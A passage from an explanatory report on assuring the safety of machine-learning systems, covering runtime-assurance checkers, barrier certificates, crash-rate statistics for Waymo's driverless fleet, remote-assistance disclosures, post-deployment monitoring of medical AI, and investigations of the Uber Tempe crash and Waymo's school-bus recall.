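This guarantee covers only the situations in the table. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that moves its assumed position by nearly 800 feet. Earlier work on safety nets verified the network over whole regions between the table's values, but for a narrower range of situations. The simplified turning system also fixes both aircraft at the same speed, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that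 a full version would have about 10,000 times as many entries per network.

A network that processes camera images cannot have such a table. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an image can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Even if a computer could store them all, someone would have to supply the correct answer for each one.

### A simple checker beside a complex controller

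Runtime assurance does not require a correct answer for every input. It is a design in which a simple, verified component takes over from a complex one before the system breaks a safety limit. Engineers also call one common form the Simplex architecture. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller, such as a network that drives a car, proposes an action.
2. A checker, written as conventional software, compares the situation with an exact safety limit.
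3. A switch passes on the proposed action as long as the limit is not about to be broken. Otherwise it hands control to a backup.
4. The backup, which engineers have verified separately, brings the system to a safe condition, for example by braking.

If the checker, switch, backup and their sensors all work, the system stays within the limit whatever the network outputs. Engineers therefore have to verify a few simple parts instead of millions of weights.

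#### When the checker must brake

The checker has to act while the backup still has time to work. Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v, its brakes take effect after a delay t, and they then slow it at a constant rate a. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle travels 7.5 m before the brakes take effect and another 18.75 m before it stops. The checker must therefore brake before the clear distance ahead falls below 26.25 m. If it brakes at 25 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s.

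| Situation | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² | 7.50 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| Same, but on a slippery road with braking at 3 m/s² | 7.50 m | 37.50 m | 45.00 m |
| Same as first row, but accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay | 7.75 m | 21.33 m | 29.08 m |
| 5 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² | 2.50 m | 2.08 m | 4.58 m |

The third row matters because the network may still be accelerating the vehicle when the checker acts. If the checker measures the distance ten times a second, the vehicle also moves 1.5 m between measurements, so the limit in the first row must rise to 27.75 m. A designer must add further margins for sensor errors and for obstacles that move towards the vehicle.

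This rule covers only obstacles that the checker can detect. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 15 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop in time. To prevent this collision, the checker would have to assume that someone might be behind the van and limit the speed to about 10.7 m/s. Many such rules would make the vehicle safer but slower.

### A network that steers an aircraft along a runway

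Researchers at NASA and Boeing applied runtime assurance to a network that guides an unmanned aircraft along a runway. The network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how much its heading differs from the runway's, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu first used a flight simulator to look for conditions in which the system failed. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line.

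The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. Earlier in the morning the runway was darker, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was clearly visible in front of the camera. The researchers also covered part of the image with a black square to imitate dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in many places, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could cause the system to fail.

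They turned these findings into rules for a conventional program that monitors the aircraft while it moves. Some rules cover the surroundings and the camera, such as the time of day and the brightness of the image. Others cover the network's output, which should not jump around or stay exactly the same for long. When a rule is broken, the program can switch to a simpler way of estimating the aircraft's position, stop the aircraft or call a remote operator.

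*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a later version that adds a second network. This network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects it when dirt covers a critical part of the lens. Another rule prevents the system from switching back and forth too often.

The work shows how engineers can turn simulator results into exact rules, but neither paper reports how many failures the monitor caught or missed. The rules' limits also need careful checking, because He and Schumann's example rule allows operation until 2.30 p.m., later than the hours in which He and colleagues found satisfactory results.

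Another example rule raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts about ten seconds. At the maximum permitted speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft with a 10-degree error moves about 28 feet sideways in that time. An aircraft that started 15 feet from the centre line and moved away from it would pass the 40-foot limit before the alarm.

The rule also relies on the network's estimate of the heading. If the network's estimates consistently show the aircraft straight and centred while it drifts towards the grass, the rule raises no alarm. Satellite navigation could provide a separate check, and He and Schumann include such a source, although they do not treat its measurements as verified. They wrote in 2024 that runtime assurance was still at an early stage for cars.

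### Checking a safety certificate during operation

A stopping-distance rule is easy to derive because a braking car moves in a simple way. For more complicated machines, researchers use a certificate, a function whose properties prove that a controller is safe. One kind, a barrier function B, assigns a number to every state x of the system, such as its position and speed. It must meet three conditions:

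- B(x) is zero or more in every state in which the system may start.
- B(x) is below zero in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) is zero or more, dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

If all three hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state from a safe starting state. For a car that is already braking at 6 m/s², a suitable function is B = d − v²/12, where d is the clear distance. As the car slows, d and v²/12 shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and a car that starts with enough room never runs out of it.

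When nobody can find a formula, researchers train a network to serve as B. They have to verify this network too, which can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested such certificates for a simulated satellite approaching another. An existing tool took 50 seconds to verify a certificate with two layers of eight neurons. After two hours, it had not finished verifying one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

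Henzinger and colleagues instead check only the states that the satellite could reach soon. At each step, their monitor calculates this region from the satellite's current position, its speed and the limits of its thrusters. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate along the part of the boundary B = 0 inside that region. If the certificate fails there, the monitor can trigger a backup. This method does not require knowledge of how the main controller works.

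The researchers ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches, and it checked up to 20 seconds ahead. A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite's controller acted every 100 milliseconds. The two smallest certificates, which the existing tool had verified, caused no alarms. For a faulty certificate with 16 layers, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 approaches when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

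An alarm means only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, so it can occur when the satellite is not about to become unsafe. Looking further ahead gives the backup more time but can also interrupt safe approaches. The car in the stopping example needs half a second before its brakes work and another 2.5 seconds to stop, so its monitor must look at least 3 seconds ahead.

The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and an average below 16 milliseconds does not show that every check does. It also relies on a correct model of how the satellite moves. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the system is already close to the edge of the safe region, the backup may react too late.

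### The conditions for a protective layer

A protective layer can make up for a network's errors only if engineers can define the hazard as an exact limit, the checker can sense it independently of the network, and the system can reach a fallback state in time. A slow factory robot like the one described earlier can meet all three conditions, because a laser measures the distance to obstacles without a camera network and the robot can stop quickly. At 2 m/s, with the same brakes and delay as the car above, it stops within 1.33 m in less than a second.

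A safety layer's independence from the network is a matter of degree. A laser sensor doesn't share the camera network's training data, but thick fog can impair both the laser and the camera. Spray or a drifting plastic bag can also produce laser readings like those of a solid obstacle. The vehicle will sometimes brake for these unnecessarily unless the designers add a second network to filter them out, but then the safety layer can make the same kinds of errors as learned alarms.

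An aircraft may meet the other conditions and still lack an easy fallback, because it cannot stop in mid-air. If its landing network fails, the backup has to keep flying the aircraft, perhaps by climbing away from the runway and using other instruments. The backup must handle wind, terrain and other traffic until the aircraft lands, so it is much harder to verify than a brake. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low. NASA's aircraft could use stopping as a fallback because it was rolling along the ground.

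Stopping is not always safe for ground vehicles either. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast lane replaces one hazard with another, and cars that stop in large numbers can block streets, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

A stopped school bus shows what happens when the checker cannot sense the hazard. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. The rule is easy to write down, and a car moving at a moderate speed can stop in time. But a laser rangefinder measures the same distance whether or not the lights are flashing. If the bus is at the side of the road and the lane ahead is empty, the clear distance may be 100 m, so the checker lets the car pass. The checker will brake for a child only after the child comes into view, which may be too late.

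To detect the lights, the checker needs a camera and software that can distinguish a flashing red light on a bus from a brake light or a reflection. That software would probably be another network, with errors of its own. Engineers could make the car stop for every large stationary vehicle, but it would then stop for every parked lorry. A transmitter on the bus could send the checker an independent signal when the lights were flashing, but this would work only for buses fitted with a transmitter.

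## Records of deployed systems

Proofs and safety layers leave gaps; a laser, for example, cannot detect a school bus's flashing lights. Once a system is in service, its operator can count the harm that results from all of them. A crash counts whether a network misread an image, a monitor missed the error or the brakes acted late, so operating records can show how safe the whole system has been. Minor crashes are common enough for their rate to be estimated within weeks, but deaths are so rare that estimating theirs takes hundreds of millions of miles. Every change to the system also makes data from earlier miles less relevant.

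### How much failure-free operation proves

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure. A trial can be a mile, an hour or a flight, as long as every trial has the same chance p of failure and none affects the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

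(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 drives without a crash, for example, the upper bound on the crash rate is 1 in 1,000 drives. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 crash-free drives are too few to establish that. Each failure raises the bound, and the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

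In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

Driving 275 million miles was out of reach in 2016. By October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 138 weeks. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, and its safety page gives 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of almost four million miles a week. At the newer pace, 275 million miles takes about 69 weeks, and the fleet probably passed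 that total in early July 2026.

Reaching the distance is enough only if nobody died. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately from crashes that caused serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes in the combined category. If none of the three was fatal, the upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the US death rate. If one was fatal, the bound rises to 1.7, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring it down to 1.09.

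Aviation sets much stricter targets. Levy and Perl put the limit for a critical function such as flight control at one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could establish such a rate for software by running it and counting failures. Their argument does not depend on how the software works, so it applies equally to neural networks.

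### Updates, new cities and earlier evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but developers keep changing their software. Suppose a company drives four million miles a week and releases a new version every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the US rate.

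Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. It says that splitting them would leave too few crashes for a statistical comparison, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Both points are fair, and researchers have long pooled different makers' versions of automatic emergency braking. But a pooled record is an average over past versions, so it would hardly change at first if the latest update doubled the risk of a rare kind of crash.

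New cities cause a similar problem. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

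A good average can also hide a failure that occurs only in one situation. Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. That September, one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off, and the incident later led to a recall. NHTSA learned of it from the news media and, given the distance the fleet had covered, judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in any crash rate.

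#### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also considered how to predict future reliability from a failure-free record. Suppose every failure rate is equally plausible before the system runs. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failing.

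Developers usually know more than this, and evidence from before an update can reduce the distance the new version needs to cover. Suppose the old version had one serious crash every 50 million miles on average. Tests of the new version suggest a 90 per cent chance that it is equally good and a 10 per cent chance that it is five times worse. The new version then covers 20 million miles without a serious crash. The chance of this is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, if the new version is equally good and e^(−2), or 14 per cent, if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is worse falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If that probability had started at 50 per cent, it would have fallen only to 17 per cent.

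The result is only as reliable as the 90 per cent figure, and simulation is one way to obtain such a figure. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show how the software handles situations that led to fatal crashes between human drivers, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that a human driver would not make, such as classing a lorry as open road.

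### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers requires counting the same kinds of crash for both. Until June 2025, US companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, whereas human drivers leave more than half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of each incident. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, and have submitted the study to a journal.

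The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cars under manual control and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 159 crashes reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

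Only Waymo published enough information about its mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles. The human figures came from police records for the same urban areas, excluding motorways, and covered about 222 billion miles. In the table, the rate ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human one. If its 95 per cent interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the two rates.

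| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

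The overall result depends on which incidents the researchers judged reportable. If they had counted all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, above the human rate of 4.06. But Waymo would only match the human rate if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. As a rough check, police involvement is recorded in 68 per cent of the crashes they judged reportable and 16 per cent of those they did not, so their sorting was imperfect but not arbitrary.

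Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Part of the difference in injuries arises because nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its rate of crashes in which an airbag inflates is lower by a similar amount.

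#### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's analysis covers more than five times the distance. The table gives crash counts calculated from its published figures. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99) |
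| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97) |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94) |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% (63–92) |

Waymo chose the methods and paid for the work, but it takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data, so others can repeat the calculations. The latest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study's main results include 85 per cent fewer serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. Even the insurance institute's study relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

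#### The choice of human baseline

The two analyses use very different human baselines. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. One reason is that Waymo assumes 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate to compensate. Another is that Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts.

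Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 90 per cent below its own baseline but only 47 per cent below the institute's. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes every alleged injury while the institute's baseline includes only those in police records. Correcting for unreported crashes matters less than the geography. Without that correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

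Both baselines are averages that include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A fleet can beat these averages and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, added a somewhat stricter baseline of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, though these can also have drunk drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92 per cent fewer than all cars.

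#### Which outcomes the mileage can settle

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Different researchers using different methods found a large reduction, and no plausible change to the baseline removes it. Researchers can also use Waymo's larger dataset to answer questions they couldn't answer with 50 million miles of data, such as whether its cars injure fewer cyclists. But for some types of crash, the difference could still be due to chance. For example, Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag inflated, compared with 13 expected.

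It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1, so a fleet that was no safer would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. That estimate may be too high for Waymo's routes, because about a fifth of the human drivers' crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, where Waymo's cars had no crashes. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Its published comparisons also exclude motorways, where it has limited mileage.

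These results do not apply to other companies. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that number is high or low.

### Remote assistance and the missing count

A fleet's crash record depends on help from its remote staff as well as on its driving software. If a person's advice prevents a crash, the record shows a safe trip, so a low crash rate doesn't show how well the software would do alone. To separate the software's contribution from the staff's, a researcher would need to know how often people help and how often their help changes what the car does.

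The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for these figures in February 2026, in a list of 14 questions. All seven described their remote staff, but none gave the frequency. Aurora, the driverless-lorry company, wrote only that it "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table summarises the companies' letters.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Information about frequency | Reason for giving no figure |
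|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | It varies | Commercially sensitive |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | It changes constantly | Not comparable between companies, could mislead, confidential |
| Motional | Suggest or approve paths | Share of requests about fixed obstacles | None stated |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | Security, privacy, confidentiality |
| Tesla | Advise and, as a last resort, drive slowly | None | Trade secrets |
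| Waymo | Advise | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secrets, and not relevant to performance |
| Zoox | Advise and suggest paths | None | None stated |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when a car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. The company says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says it has never used it outside training.

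#### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Waymo's letter gives the most detailed reasons for keeping the figures secret. Waymo argues that rivals could use them to judge its engineering progress and growth plans. It also argues that the number of requests reveals little about the driving software, because cars request advice even when they could proceed safely and resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Some requests are only for a person to check whether the car is clean.

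Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects another motive. According to Futurism, she told Wired that companies withhold the figures because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are." Markey's office argues that companies that make bold claims about safety owe the public this information.

Waymo is right that a raw count of requests would be hard to interpret, because it could fall if the software improved or if engineers set it to request help less readily. But the senator's office also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although cleanliness checks and questions that the car resolved by itself would not affect it. The trade-secret argument is stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure to a regulator. Waymo itself objected to putting the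 figures in a letter that might be published without legal protection.

Staff numbers set only a loose upper limit on how much help the cars receive. The roughly 70 assistants on duty at Waymo, about half of them in the Philippines, provide just under 12,000 hours of work a week. If a typical answer took 30 seconds, they could give at most 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every three miles driven. The true number is probably much lower, since assistants spend some of their time waiting for requests.

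According to Motional's letter, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual fixed obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its software has become better at driving around them, but the percentages do not show whether remote interactions have become less frequent overall. For example, if the company had 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022 and has 20 now, those about obstacles have fallen from 90 to about 1. If it has 200 now, those about obstacles have fallen to 12, but all others have risen from 10 to 188.

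The companies also gave different figures for the delay between car and assistant. Waymo's median delay in one direction is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad, while May Mobility's worst case is 500. A car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 7 metres in half a second. All the companies say their software would reject advice that had become unsafe. The office doubts this, because the car described earlier drove past a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer about the bus.

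### Medicine, where the correct answer may never arrive

A missed diagnosis, unlike a serious car crash, may go unnoticed for years, so a medical system can have a clean record simply because nobody has checked its results. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that the correct answers needed for such checks are often late, expensive or unavailable. They cite a review that found only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release.

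IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, screens photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes without a doctor reading the images. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative one return for another test in a year.

In the approval trial, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care clinics and had enough data to analyse 819. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to provide the ground truth. The system detected 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease (95 per cent interval 81.8 to 91.2) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others (88.3 to 92.7). The company that developed the system paid for the trial.

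Clinics that use the system outside the trial do not have the reading centre. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system refers 87 of these patients and 84 healthy people to a specialist, who can tell them apart. It sends home the other 829, including 13 with the disease. The clinic's records will show the false alarms among people who attend their specialist appointments, but not the 13 missed cases. If the system became worse at detecting the disease after a change of camera, the clinic might notice only a drop in referrals, which would also happen if its patients were healthier.

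Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of autonomous eye screening among young people with diabetes. Everyone in the group given the automatic test at their clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. A system that misses one case in eight may still find more disease than a specialist whom most patients never visit. But the trial mainly measured how many patients completed an examination, so it does not show whether the system is as accurate in everyday use as it was in the approval trial.

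By the sample-size formula given earlier, specialists would need to examine about 800 randomly chosen people with negative results to detect a doubling in missed cases. In the example, about 1.5 per cent of the people whom the system clears have the disease, and that share would rise to about 3 per cent if the system began to miss twice as many cases. A large network of clinics could examine 800 people in a year, but someone would have to pay for examinations that the system was meant to make unnecessary.

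A single sample of 800 would still miss a decline that affected only some patients. A clinic that wanted the same assurance for each of five patient groups would need about 4,000 examinations. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide worse performance in particular groups. They propose statistical tests like those described earlier, with the limit set at a fall in performance that would matter clinically. They say that clinicians currently check performance manually and sporadically, and warn that patients may suffer significant harm before anyone notices a decline.

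## Investigations of individual failures

Investigating a single incident can often establish how a failure happened and how people found out about it, which failure counts rarely show. For a system that may run unwatched, the most useful questions are whether a person was watching, who noticed the failure, how long that took and whether the correction worked.

### A test driver at the wheel: the Uber crash in Tempe

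On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver was at the wheel to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had programmed a one-second pause at this point because they were worried about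 false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

The earlier formula gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres at 44 miles an hour. Without braking, a car at that speed covers this distance in 2.1 seconds. The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software identified the danger too late.

The driver had repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency, which psychologists had been measuring for decades. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It could check recordings of its drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

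After the crash, Uber stopped its road tests and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified. It also removed the one-second pause and put a second person back in each car. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, braking began more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but not that they would prevent different ones.

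### School buses in Atlanta

A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA, the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side, passing the stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side.

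Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. A car approaching from the right might indeed have no view of a sign on the left.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six such cases in Atlanta since May, the latest on 11 November. Videos of the six incidents show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times.

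### Cameras on the buses in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much better records. In 2024 it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. After the Atlanta incident, the district searched its recordings for Waymo cars. By 20 November 2025 it had documented 19 violations since the school year began in August. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

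None of the bus drivers had reported these incidents. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin that the district discovered them only by reviewing the video (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The recordings already showed what the vehicles had done, but nobody had looked for this kind of error until a news story from another state drew attention to it.

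### The software release that Waymo blamed

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which it installed widely in mid-September. Waymo programs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles, so a car in a bus's way should move. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

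The error therefore arose after the car had stopped or begun to stop for the bus. A runtime monitor that checked only whether the network had recognised the bus would not have raised an alarm.

The first event Waymo attributed to this fault also occurred on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring, without a police citation. The recall report gives no location, so this event may or may not be the Atlanta incident.

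| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event caused by the fault |
| October | Engineers find the fault while analysing a rise in illegal passes |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
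| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo began installing a correction 44 days after the first known event and finished 56 days after it. No car had to go to a garage. The recall in December did not change any car on the road because every car already had the new software.

If the fault was new in August, the 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by July could not have revealed it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued that a new fault would weaken safety claims based on earlier miles, while one that had always existed would raise the question of why Waymo hadn't found it.

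However, the August release may not explain every incident. The Atlanta school system's count begins in May, three months before that release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two school systems had documented 25 incidents by late November. Some of the other 13 may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. But a fix for cars that see a stop sign and move off too soon would not correct a failure to see the sign.

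### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin district in a letter of 5 November that it had updated the software to resolve the problem. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since that letter. The cars received the update gradually until 17 November, so some of the five violations may have involved cars that did not yet have it, which makes them weaker evidence against the fix.

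This explanation cannot account for later incidents. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January 2026 the district's total had reached 24.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and continued to operate. The company already believed that its cars were better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal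 school bus passing*, 2025).

Koopman suggests that Waymo could have taken other measures, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. Either would have protected children while engineers looked for the remaining causes. These measures would also have had drawbacks for passengers and Waymo, including lost trips at busy times of day.

Waymo restricted its cars much faster after an incident on a flooded road. An empty car encountered impassable water on 20 April 2026, and Waymo tightened its weather controls and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Keeping cars away from floods does not require a network to recognise deep water reliably. Waymo could have restricted its cars around school buses in the same way.

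### The remote assistant who answered "No"

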